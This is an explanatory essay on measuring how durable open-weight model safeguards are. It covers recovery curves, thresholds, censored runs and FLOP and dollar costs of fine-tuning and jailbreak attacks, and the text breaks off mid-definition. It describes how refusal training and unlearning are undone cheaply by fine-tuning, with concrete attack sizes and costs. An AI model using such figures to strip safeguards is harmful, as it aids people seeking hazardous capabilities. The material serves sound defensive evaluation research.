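# Measuring how durable AI model safeguards are by the compute and data needed to undo them

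## Why one score after one attack says too little

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a current language model, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers build safeguards into such models before release so that the models will not, for example, help someone make a weapon. Anyone with the weights can then undo those safeguards by training the model further. A safeguard's durability is the amount of work it takes to undo it, which researchers measure in training steps, training examples, computing operations or money.

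A developer cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can also switch off external filters that screen its inputs and outputs, which leaves only the safeguards the developer trained into the weights.

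### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers have three main ways to keep a model from helping with harmful requests. In refusal training, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it learns to decline such requests, but the underlying knowledge stays in the model. Unlearning targets that knowledge. After the main training, the developer trains the model further so that it fails on, say, dangerous biology but still does well on everything else. In filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents from the training text before the main training, so the model never learns from them.

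In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call a safeguard ignorance-based, as opposed to refusal-based, when the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe a model with filtered training data that could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or a scientific paper. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. They also conclude that filtering out a whole field of science is a more durable safeguard than filtering for a tendency such as toxicity.

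### Steps, batches, tokens and epochs

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, and is the usual way to adapt a model to a particular job. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker tries to undo a safeguard by training the model on examples of the behaviour that the developer tried to prevent.

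At each training step, the model processes a small group of examples called a batch. The training program measures how far the model's predictions are from the target text, called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. An epoch is one pass through the full set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant of fine-tuning that needs less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

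In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked defended models with 9,000 training examples in batches of eight, so a full run of three epochs took 3,375 steps. They repeated every run at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and plotted the results against the number of tokens processed, including repeats in later epochs. The size of one full run can therefore be given as 9,000 distinct examples, 27,000 examples processed or 3,375 steps.

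The size of an attack can be counted in training examples or training steps, and the two are easy to confuse. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when outside teams retest the defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps. At eight examples per step, 5,000 examples is 625 steps. A developer's claim of 5,000 may therefore not conflict with an outside retest if it counts examples, but may differ from it by a factor of ten or more if it counts steps.

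### The usual test

Researchers who propose a defence usually score the released model for harmfulness, fine-tune it with a fixed attack, and score it again. They also score it on ordinary tasks, because a model that has lost its general capability is of little use to an attacker.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did more testing than most, but still averaged the results into a single score after attack, which they reported beside the score before it. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on a model to test their defence, TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind, so the test is a safe stand-in, and random guessing would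 score 25%. The team assumed an attacker with limited compute, and gave 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit.

Even this much testing is unusual at release. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported running fine-tuning attacks before publishing it. Academic defences are hard to compare because researchers seldom test them on the same benchmarks. Hossain and colleagues looked at which of six common benchmarks had been used to test four well-known defences. Two defences had been tested on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, and each of the other five benchmarks had been used for only one defence.

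Even with a shared measure, one score after one attack would not show how long a model's safeguards held. Suppose two open-weight models, A and B, both score 26% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test, at release, and each is then attacked with the same 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Model A stays at 26% for 400 steps before its score starts to climb, while model B's score starts to climb after 50, but both end at 65%.

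| Attack stops after | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 26% | 26% |
| 50 steps | 26% | 26% |
| 300 steps | 26% | 62% |
| 1,000 steps | 65% | 65% |

A researcher who tests after 50 steps will report that both safeguards work. One who tests after 1,000 steps will report that both failed, and one who tests after 300 will report that A's safeguard works and B's does not. All three measurements are correct, but none shows that A's safeguard held eight times as long as B's, because each was taken at a single point in the attack. A recovery curve shows this difference by plotting harmful capability against the attacker's cumulative effort.

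Step counts also don't show how many different examples an attack used. At eight examples a step, 400 steps could mean 3,200 different examples or the same 400 examples repeated eight times. That difference matters to an attacker who has plenty of computing power but very little data.

A single score still says too little when the attack is stronger, because a strong enough attack defeats nearly every safeguard. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trial settings for each pairing of attack and model, and kept only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader of how fully an answer complies with a harmful request. The most damaging attack pushed the rating above 0.74 for all 21 models, including five with special defences. This is a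 valuable warning about open weights in general, but it barely distinguishes better safeguards from worse ones, since they all fail and the remaining differences are in how much work the attack took.

The last score may not be the one that matters to an attacker, either. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, on a defended version of the model Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell to 0.241 by the end, while the average score on general tests dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker who saves copies during the run can keep whichever suits best, but a researcher who scores only the final model would miss the peak. Across all 72 of their attacks on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, but how high it went varied widely with the model, the defence and the learning rate.

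### Where the idea of measuring effort came from

Security researchers met this problem some years earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker finds the alteration through repeated small adjustments, called iterations, within a perturbation budget, which is a limit on how far the image may change. Researchers kept proposing defences that soon failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the mistakes behind this pattern. One of the most common was that a defence's inventors stopped their own attack on it too early.

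Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations. If the curve has not levelled off, the attack needs to run longer. A quick check is to double the iterations and see whether the attack does any better. On standard image sets, attacks with full access to the model generally settle within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though researchers have found cases that needed a million. Carlini and colleagues saw little value in a defence that withstands 100 iterations but fails at 1,000, because few realistic attackers could run 100 but not 1,000.

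They also wanted a second plot, of success against the perturbation budget, extended until the attack succeeds every time. An attacker with no limit must always succeed, since it can replace the picture with a different one. For unlimited attacks, they therefore advised researchers to report how much distortion the attack needed instead of its success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applied both kinds of curve to 16 defences and 15 attacks on two image datasets, because accuracy at one chosen budget may not reflect a defence's full behaviour.

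Open-weight models are in much the same position as a classifier facing an unlimited attacker, so it also makes sense to ask how much effort an attack on them took. Carlini and colleagues, however, used the iteration plot mainly to check that the attack was working properly, and cared about the level at which the curve settled. With fine-tuning attacks, the effort is itself the result, and a curve that starts to rise at 400 steps is better for the defender than one that starts to rise at 50.

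Their remark about realistic attackers still applies, since someone who can run 50 steps of fine-tuning can very likely run 400. Zloczower and colleagues add that the defender has to fix the safeguard at release, while the attacker sees the released model before deciding how long to train. An attacker is therefore free to train past a tester's chosen limit of 500 steps.

### Self-destructing models

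A Stanford group proposed that safeguards should aim to raise the compute, data and talent an attacker needs, and that this should be measured against starting from an untrained model. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) wanted models that would still serve their intended purpose but would be so hard to adapt to a harmful one that the attacker might as well start from scratch. (Eric Mitchell and Peter Henderson contributed equally, and later papers tend to cite the work under Henderson's name.)

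For data, they fix the number of examples *n* and ask how much better the attacker does with the released model than with a randomly initialised one, meaning a network of the same design whose weights are random numbers:

advantage from *n* examples = best harmful performance starting from the released model − best harmful performance starting from the random model

"Best" means the best result across all the training methods and settings that the attacker has the resources to try. The compute measure instead fixes the level of performance, and subtracts the compute needed to reach it with the released model from the compute needed with the random one. The blocking has worked fully if the difference is zero or less, because downloading the model then gives the attacker no advantage.

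Their experiment covered only the data side. It used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of short professional biographies. The desired task was to predict a person's profession from the text. The "harmful" task was to predict the person's gender, as a stand-in for the kind of profiling a repressive government might want. At first the gender task was too easy. A randomly initialized model passed 90% accuracy with only ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for a safeguard to remove. The researchers therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

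They then trained the model with a method they named meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). In each of 50,000 rounds, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the gender task for a few steps. MLAC then adjusts the original weights so that the attacker would have done badly, while the model still does well on professions. A model that always gives the wrong answer to a two-way question has in effect learned the right one, so the researchers let the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs and flip them back.

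The real test was harder on the defence than the simulated attack. The attacker had 20, 50, 100 or 200 examples, up to 1,000 steps, and 50 attempts at finding good training settings, which it could tune on the same data that the researchers used for the final score. The researchers repeated everything six times with different random seeds and samples. Mitchell and colleagues plot the resulting accuracies on a scale from 55% to 80% but don't list them. At all four dataset sizes, the attacker reached nearly the same accuracy with the MLAC model as with the random model. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect on what the attacker achieved. The length of the simulated attack mattered a great deal, and simulating 16 steps brought the attacker down to near the random model's level. The blocked model also beat ordinary BERT-tiny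 at naming professions, as expected, since the researchers had trained it on that task.

This is a small result, from a tiny model and a two-way question, and the attacker had at most 200 examples. The researchers had also told the method in advance which harm to block, and they left the compute side, which they had carefully defined, to later work. Tamirisa and colleagues found a further weakness when they tried the same kind of objective, which pushes up the attacker's loss, on much larger language models. The defended model learned to make the loss spike during the attacker's first few steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low, so the model would look very well protected in a short test.

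### Why cost and not impossibility

The comparison with a random model also shows the limit of what any safeguard can do. Someone with enough data, computing power and skill can train a model from nothing, whatever safeguards a released model has. Mitchell and colleagues concede that even a random model may learn the harmful task where data is cheap and plentiful. For the same reason, Tamirisa and colleagues leave out attackers who could use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous.

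At best, a safeguard can make retraining a released model take as much compute and data as training a new one from scratch. In practice the limit may be much lower, since an attacker who finds one open-weight model too hard to retrain can switch to another with weaker protection. It is also unclear whether defenders can get close to this limit. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker for much longer.

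## Building a recovery curve

To draw a recovery curve, a researcher fine-tunes the released model as an attacker would, stops at intervals, and gives the model two tests at each stop. One measures harmful capability, for instance with WMDP-Bio. The other measures general capability, for instance with MMLU. Let *c* be the effort spent so far, H(*c*) the harmful score at that point and G(*c*) the general score. Then:

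recovery cost = the smallest *c* at which H(*c*) ≥ *T* and G(*c*) ≥ *F*

*T* is the recovery threshold, the harmful score at which the safeguard counts as undone, and *F* is the floor, the lowest general score the attacker would accept. The result is the compute-to-recovery if *c* measures training compute, or the sample-to-recovery if *c* measures distinct examples or tokens.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use a stricter definition of recovery time for proofs. It is the number of weight updates after which the model's expected loss on the attacker's data first falls to a chosen level, or infinity if it never does. For a group of attacks, it is the time of the fastest one. An update count leaves out any changes the attacker makes to the weights before training, so an estimate of total compute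 has to add the compute those changes use.

As an example, take a model that scores 0.25 on WMDP-Bio at release, while the same model without the safeguard scores 0.65. An attack on it might go like this:

| Steps | Harmful score H | General score G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 800 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 1,600 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

If the attacker will accept losing a tenth of the general score, the floor for that score is 0.495. This excludes the last row, even though it has the highest harmful score.

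### The floor

Small changes to the floor on general capability can change whether a defence counts as successful. Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, a defence meant to make a model's general capability collapse under harmful fine-tuning, on the model Zephyr. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and the general capability score fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of 13%. The defence worked under the rule Hossain and colleagues use, which allows a loss of at most 10%, but it would fail under a rule that allowed 15%.

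The choice of reference model for the floor also matters. Another defence, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model's general score was only 0.425 at release, against 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. If the floor were nine tenths of the undefended score, this model would be below it before any attack. The compute and data needed to undo its safeguards would then count as infinite, and the defence would look durable because its developer had damaged the model. Setting the floor relative to the released model avoids this, as long as the researcher also reports how much general capability the defence removed.

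### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed score, such as 0.50. It means the same thing for every model, and an expert could tie it to a judgment about danger. But a weak model might score below 0.50 even without a safeguard, and would then look well protected. Whether a model falls below the threshold also depends on the version of the test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*. The one with no safeguard scored 53% on all of WMDP-Bio but 43% on the questions left after removing those that other models could guess.

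A researcher can instead set the threshold at a fraction *f* of the gap between the released model and the undefended one:

*T* = release score + *f* × (undefended score − release score)

In the example the gap is 0.40, so half the gap gives 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, and nine tenths gives 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. Using fractions of the gap makes models of different ability easier to compare because it adjusts for how much there was to recover.

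The third choice is parity, which means the attacked model must match the undefended one. This is the same formula with *f* = 1. Applied to the run in the table, with the floor at 0.495, the thresholds give very different answers:

| Threshold | Score needed | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | 0.45 | 400 steps |
| Fixed score | 0.50 | 800 steps |
| Nine tenths of the gap | 0.61 | not reached within 1,600 steps |
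| Parity | 0.65 | not reached within 1,600 steps |

Defining full recovery as parity can make the result depend on tiny differences. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, their six defended versions ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version with 0.528. By strict parity, none of the six safeguards was undone at the end of the run, though in practice all of them were. A threshold of nine tenths of the gap keeps most of the meaning of parity without depending on a difference of 0.001.

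For a knowledge test, the undefended model's score before any attack is a reasonable reference, because that model already has the knowledge. For refusals, the reference has to be the undefended model's score after the same attack. The undefended models in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments still had their ordinary safety training, and most of them became harmful only under attack. Training on biology papers might also raise an undefended model's biology score, so it is safest to attack both the defended and undefended models in either case and plot both curves.

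### Runs that never reach the threshold

In the example, the attack had not reached parity when testing stopped at 1,600 steps, and it might do so at 2,000 steps or never. Statisticians call such a result censored. If a patient is still alive when a drug trial ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. A censored run likewise gives only a lower limit on the number of steps needed for recovery, so a researcher should report this one as "more than 1,600 steps".

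For VAA on Zephyr, Zloczower and colleagues can report only that reaching any threshold above 0.069 takes more than 3,375 steps, the length of their longest attack. They say they don't know whether the defence would hold for longer.

When some runs are censored, the median is more reliable than the mean. Suppose three attacks on a model reach the threshold after 300, 500 and 900 steps, and two more have not reached it by step 1,600. Leaving out the last two gives a mean of 567 steps, which makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. Counting them as 1,600 gives 980, which is still too low. The median is 900 however many steps the two unfinished runs would have needed, and it can be calculated as long as fewer than half of the runs are censored.

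### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines a recovery measure called relearn time, the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the deleted data. A short relearn time suggests that much of the information is still in the weights.

Relearn time is hard to interpret alone, since some data is easy for any model to learn. The anamnesis index (from the Greek for recollection) deals with this by comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the data:

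anamnesis index = relearn time of the unlearned model ÷ relearn time of a model that never saw the data

Each model only has to come within α% of the original accuracy, because waiting for an exact match can mislead. If the unlearned model takes two epochs and the model that never saw the data takes eight, the index is 0.25, which suggests the unlearning left much of the information in place. An index near 1 means the unlearned model has no head start. The reasoning is similar to Mitchell and colleagues' comparison with a random model, except that the comparison model here has learned everything but the data to be forgotten.

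Neither measure is easy to apply to large language models. The index needs a model trained without the data, which for a language model means another pretraining run. Whole epochs are also too coarse a unit. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' attacks on defended models, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, so relearn time would be about one epoch for both strong and weak defences. The survey rates relearn time as easy to understand but weak as a test.

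### What to put on the horizontal axis

The same attack can look large or small depending on whether it is measured in tokens or chip-hours. One of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens of biology papers over two epochs. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

| Unit | Size of the attack | What the number leaves out |
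|---|---|---|
| Distinct documents | 24,453 papers | how long they are and how hard they are to find |
| Distinct tokens | about 152 million | how often the attacker repeats them |
| Tokens processed | 305 million | the size of the model |
| Steps | about 9,300 | the batch size |
| Computing operations | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | data, memory and failed attempts |
| GPU-hours | 34 | the type of chip |
| Dollars | about $234 | the date and the seller |

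(The step count assumes that every training sequence is full, and the dollar figure uses a rental price from late November 2026.)

Steps are the most common unit in papers on safeguards and the least informative, because a step can be any size. A step count gives almost no idea of the effort without the batch size and sequence length. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks used up to 32,768 tokens per step (16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens). When they pretrained the same models, each step covered 4,194,304 tokens, 128 times as many. At the pretraining batch size, the whole attack would take 73 steps.

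When an attacker trains for several epochs, the number of tokens processed exceeds the number of distinct tokens, here by a factor of two. A curve of tokens processed therefore doesn't show how much data the attacker needed, and a thorough test would also plot recovery against distinct data. Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of training and kept the 9,000 examples fixed, so their curves cannot show how many examples recovery requires.

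Even token counts can differ in what they include. Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens in the responses the model learns to produce, not those in the prompts. The model still has to process the prompts, so compute calculated from their token axis would be too low.

### The case for FLOPs

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computer chips do when they run a neural network. (FLOPs per second measures speed, but papers often use nearly the same abbreviation for both.) The most developed argument for measuring attacks in FLOPs comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals without changing its weights. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual practice of reporting an attack's success rate after a fixed number of tries, since one kind of try can take far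 more computation than another. It borrows the idea of a work factor from classical security, which is the amount of computation needed to break a system.

There are three reasons to measure an attack's compute in FLOPs. An attack's FLOP count stays the same whatever chip it runs on, while its running time can vary by orders of magnitude. FLOPs also put different kinds of work on one scale, such as gradient calculations, replies from the target model and replies from a second model that rewrites the prompts. And a researcher can convert FLOPs into energy, GPU-hours or dollars by multiplying by a factor that depends on the hardware or the rental contract.

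Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three jailbreak attacks on ten models, with up to ten tries per harmful request, and plotted the success rate against the average FLOPs used per request. The compute to 50% risk is the average FLOPs per request at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. On the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten tries, but they needed different amounts of compute. An attack that uses gradients to search for a string of text needed 59 trillion FLOPs per request to reach 50%, and an attack that reuses stock templates needed 9 trillion.

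The curves for Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training also crossed under an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. The ordinary version was more resistant at low compute, but less resistant at higher compute. The average over all kinds of harm also hid large differences between categories. For the safety-trained model under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end.

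Their treatment of censored runs is less helpful, because they record the compute as infinite whenever an attack doesn't reach 50% success within ten tries. Under the gradient attack, the figure is infinite for ordinary Qwen3-4B and 189 trillion FLOPs for the safety-trained version. After ten tries, the attack had succeeded on 36% of requests against the ordinary model and 67% against the safety-trained one. That difference is real but not infinite, and the ordinary model could have passed 50% by fifteen tries. In another test, attack strings developed on a small Qwen model succeeded on only 15% of requests against the larger Qwen3-8B, and the curve had levelled off by then. Both results are recorded as infinite, but only the flat curve is much evidence that more compute wouldn't help. Plotting each curve up to the point where testing stopped shows which case it is.

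Attacking a larger model takes more FLOPs even if its safeguard is no better, because the FLOPs needed to process a token grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, the compute the gradient attack needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold, but model size rose about 15-fold, so most of the apparent gain in robustness comes from the extra compute per token. To judge the safeguard alone, it makes more sense to compare a defended model with an undefended model of the same size.

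FLOP counts also leave out memory, delays between chips and how well the work divides among them, as Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge. For fine-tuning attacks, the larger omission is whether the attacker can find suitable documents to train on. Jailbreaking also needs attack compute for each request, while fine-tuning needs it only once, after which the attacker can ask the model anything.

### From tokens to dollars

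The conversion from tokens to FLOPs is short. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the program works out how to adjust every parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOPs. The total is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. For an attack of 300 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model:

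300 million tokens × 6.9 billion parameters × 6 FLOPs ≈ 1.24 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their model on 550 billion tokens, so the attack's 300 million tokens were 0.055% of the pretraining total. If each token takes the same compute in both cases, the attack also used 0.055% of the pretraining compute. Comparing FLOP totals can give a different answer if they are based on different rates per token. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token in pretraining, mainly because they recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, and reported a total of 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs. Dividing the attack's 1.24 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by that total gives 0.04%, which is too low because the attack figure is based on a lower rate.

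To get GPU-hours, a researcher divides by the speed of the chip. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOPs per second, but O'Brien and colleagues averaged 558 trillion in pretraining, 56% of the peak. At the speed they achieved:

1.24 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs ÷ 5.58 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second ≈ 22,300 seconds ≈ 6.2 GPU-hours

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 per GPU-hour on 28 November, so the attack would cost about $18. At the measured rate of 8.32 FLOPs, it would take 8.6 GPU-hours and cost $25. A full pretraining run took 15,632 GPU-hours, which would cost about $46,000 at the same price, so the $25 attack would cost 0.055% as much.

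The real attacks cost much more than this. Two H200s running for 17 hours use 34 GPU-hours, which cost $234 at the EconoTimes price of $6.88 an hour, about thirteen times the first estimate. The attack took five and a half times as many GPU-hours as calculated, on a chip that rents for more than twice as much. A small fine-tuning job probably keeps a chip much less busy than a carefully tuned pretraining run on 128 chips does. The formula therefore estimates the cost for a very efficient attacker, and measured GPU-hours are better where they are available.

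Rental prices also change quickly. An H200 rented for $4.56 an hour in early September 2026, according to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, so the same 34 GPU-hours would have cost $155. Even on a single date, the price depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that price in mid-October from an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Higher rental prices don't make a safeguard more durable, so papers should report FLOPs or GPU-hours along with the price they assumed, so that later readers can recalculate the cost.

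These figures exclude failed attempts. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. Forty attempts at this size would take 1,360 GPU-hours and cost about $9,400, though an attacker could do much of the searching with shorter runs. The search adds to the cost for an attacker who has to find working settings, but not for one who copies them from a published source.

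### One long run or many short ones

The least compute-intensive way to draw a curve is to run one long attack and test the model along the way. Zloczower and colleagues did this, saving 21 checkpoints (copies of the model) in each 3,375-step run. The problem is that the learning rate usually follows a schedule that depends on the run's planned length. Theirs rose from zero over the first 337 steps and then gradually declined. The model saved at step 300 had therefore never trained at the full rate, and the first checkpoint, saved while the rate was still zero, was identical to the released model.

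An attacker limited to 300 steps would warm up the learning rate faster than in a longer run, finish its decline by step 300 and perhaps choose a higher rate. This could well do more damage in 300 steps than the longer run had done by the same point. Early checkpoints from a long run therefore tend to overstate the compute needed for recovery, which makes a safeguard look more durable at the small compute budgets available to weak attackers. Zloczower and colleagues list this among their limitations.

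The alternative is to do a separate run for each budget, with a schedule fitted to that budget. If the budgets double from 100 steps up to 3,200, all the runs together take 6,300 steps, just under twice the longest run. Most of the compute goes to tuning, because each budget needs its own search for the best settings. A compromise is to draw a rough curve from the long run's checkpoints, then concentrate the tuning on budgets just below the point where that curve appears to cross the threshold.

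### How much error is in a curve

Researchers test the model only at intervals during the attack, so they don't know exactly when it crosses the threshold. In the worked example, the harmful score passed 0.45 somewhere between 200 and 400 steps, and the reported figure of 400 is the upper end of that range. Linear interpolation puts the crossing near 370. Each of Zloczower and colleagues' checkpoints is about one and a half times as far into the run as the last, so using the first checkpoint above the threshold could overstate the length of attack needed by up to 50%. That error is harmless if one safeguard lasts ten times as long as another, but serious if the claimed advantage is 30%.

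The tests are also noisy, because they have a limited number of questions. O'Brien and colleagues' harder version of WMDP-Bio has 868 questions. For a model that gets about 45% of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 3.3 percentage points either way. On their 1,076-question version, where the model never sees the answer choices side by side, it is about 3 points. Zloczower and colleagues measured general capability with 600 questions, which gives a margin of about 4 points. A floor that allows a tenth off a score of 0.55 allows 5.5 points, so a model that seems to sit just above or just below it may be on the other side. (Testing every checkpoint on the same questions helps, since much of the luck in which questions came up then cancels out.)

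This noise shifts the estimated number of steps needed for recovery more where the curve is flatter. In the example, the score rises 14 points between 200 and 400 steps, so an error of 3 points moves the crossing by about 16%. Between 800 and 1,600 steps it rises only 5 points, and the same error moves the crossing by about 50%. This is a good reason to report the steps needed to close half the gap as well as nine tenths of it. The halfway point usually lies on the steep part of the curve, where the measurement is more reliable, although nine tenths is closer to what an attacker wants.

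Frequent testing introduces its own bias, because each extra test is another chance for a lucky score to cross the threshold early. A simple remedy is to require the score to stay above the threshold at two checkpoints in a row.

An attacked model may also cross the threshold without recovering much biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. The half-gap threshold in the worked example is 45%, so a model could reach it by learning to favour long answers. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions those models could guess and added the version without side-by-side choices.

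Repeating an attack with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the training examples, can give a different curve. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, while Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten seeds and reported confidence intervals. With several seeds, the result can depend on whether the researcher averages the curves or the steps at which they reach the threshold. Suppose one curve jumps from 0.25 to 0.65 at step 100 and another makes the same jump at step 900. The averaged curve stays at 0.45 between those steps, so it reaches a threshold of 0.45 at step 100 but a threshold of 0.46 only at step 900. Averaging the steps gives 500 for either threshold, although neither run reached the threshold at that step.

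An attacker who can repeat the attack will keep the run that recovered at 100. O'Brien and colleagues plot the average of four runs, two that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA. If one method works better than the other, an attacker would use that one, and the average would overstate the compute and data the attack needs.

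## Reducing many curves to one number

A thorough test of one safeguard produces a recovery curve for every combination of attack, setting and random seed, which is far too many curves to compare across ten safeguards. A researcher can reduce each curve to the harmful score at a fixed effort, or to the effort at which the score reaches a threshold. The area under the curve has the advantage of using the whole curve. Researchers have long used areas to compare learning algorithms, and the problems they encountered also arise with safeguards.

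### Loss–data curves

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose a representation of data, meaning a re-description of, for example, an image that a small model can learn from more easily than from the pixels. The usual test is to train a small model on each representation with a fixed number of labelled examples and keep the one that gives the lowest loss. Whitney and colleagues instead plotted the loss against the number of examples. Fine-tuning a released model is a similar problem. The more hazardous knowledge the weights still hold, the fewer examples it takes to bring it back, so a representation that makes learning fast corresponds to a safeguard that fails quickly.

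The best representation can depend on how many examples the researcher uses. In a constructed case, an exact rule determines each label from the *d* bits of the input. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time, and the other is the raw input. The copy gives 90% accuracy at once and never improves. The raw input is useless at first, but after somewhat more than *d* examples a learner can work out the rule and get everything right. It therefore ranks above the copy only if the test uses enough examples.

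Whitney and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they compared three representations of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One was the raw pixels, one came from a network trained on photographs, and one came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | Surplus description length |
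|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 | 261 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 | more than 1,705 |

The autoencoder ranked first with 60 examples and last with 31,936. The ranking at 60 examples was also of little use, because none of the three losses was close to 0.1.

The last two columns hold the measures that Whitney and colleagues proposed. Both start from a loss ε that counts as solving the task:

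ε sample complexity = the smallest *n* at which L(*n*) ≤ ε

surplus description length = the sum over all *n* of max(0, L(*n*) − ε)

Here L(*n*) is the expected loss after training on *n* examples. The ε sample complexity is the same idea as the sample-to-recovery. Surplus description length takes its name from information theory, where the sum of the losses is the length of the message needed to send all the labels using a model that keeps learning along the way. The surplus counts only the loss above ε. If ε is 0.1 and the loss is 0.5 for the first 100 examples and 0.1 from then on, the surplus is 100 × 0.4 = 40, however many more examples the researcher uses. The plain sum grows from 140 after 1,000 examples to about 100,000 after a million.

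When the data runs out too early, both measures give only a lower bound, as a censored run does. Without more data, we can't tell whether the autoencoder's surplus of "more than 1,705" is higher or lower than the 1,837 for raw pixels.

For a recovery curve, the surplus corresponds to the area between the curve and the recovery threshold *T*, counted only while the harmful score is below *T*. This area reflects both how long the safeguard kept the score below *T* and how far below, and it stops growing once the score stays at or above *T*.

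### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a different area for open-weight models. At each checkpoint *c* they compute

tamper resistance score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × general capability

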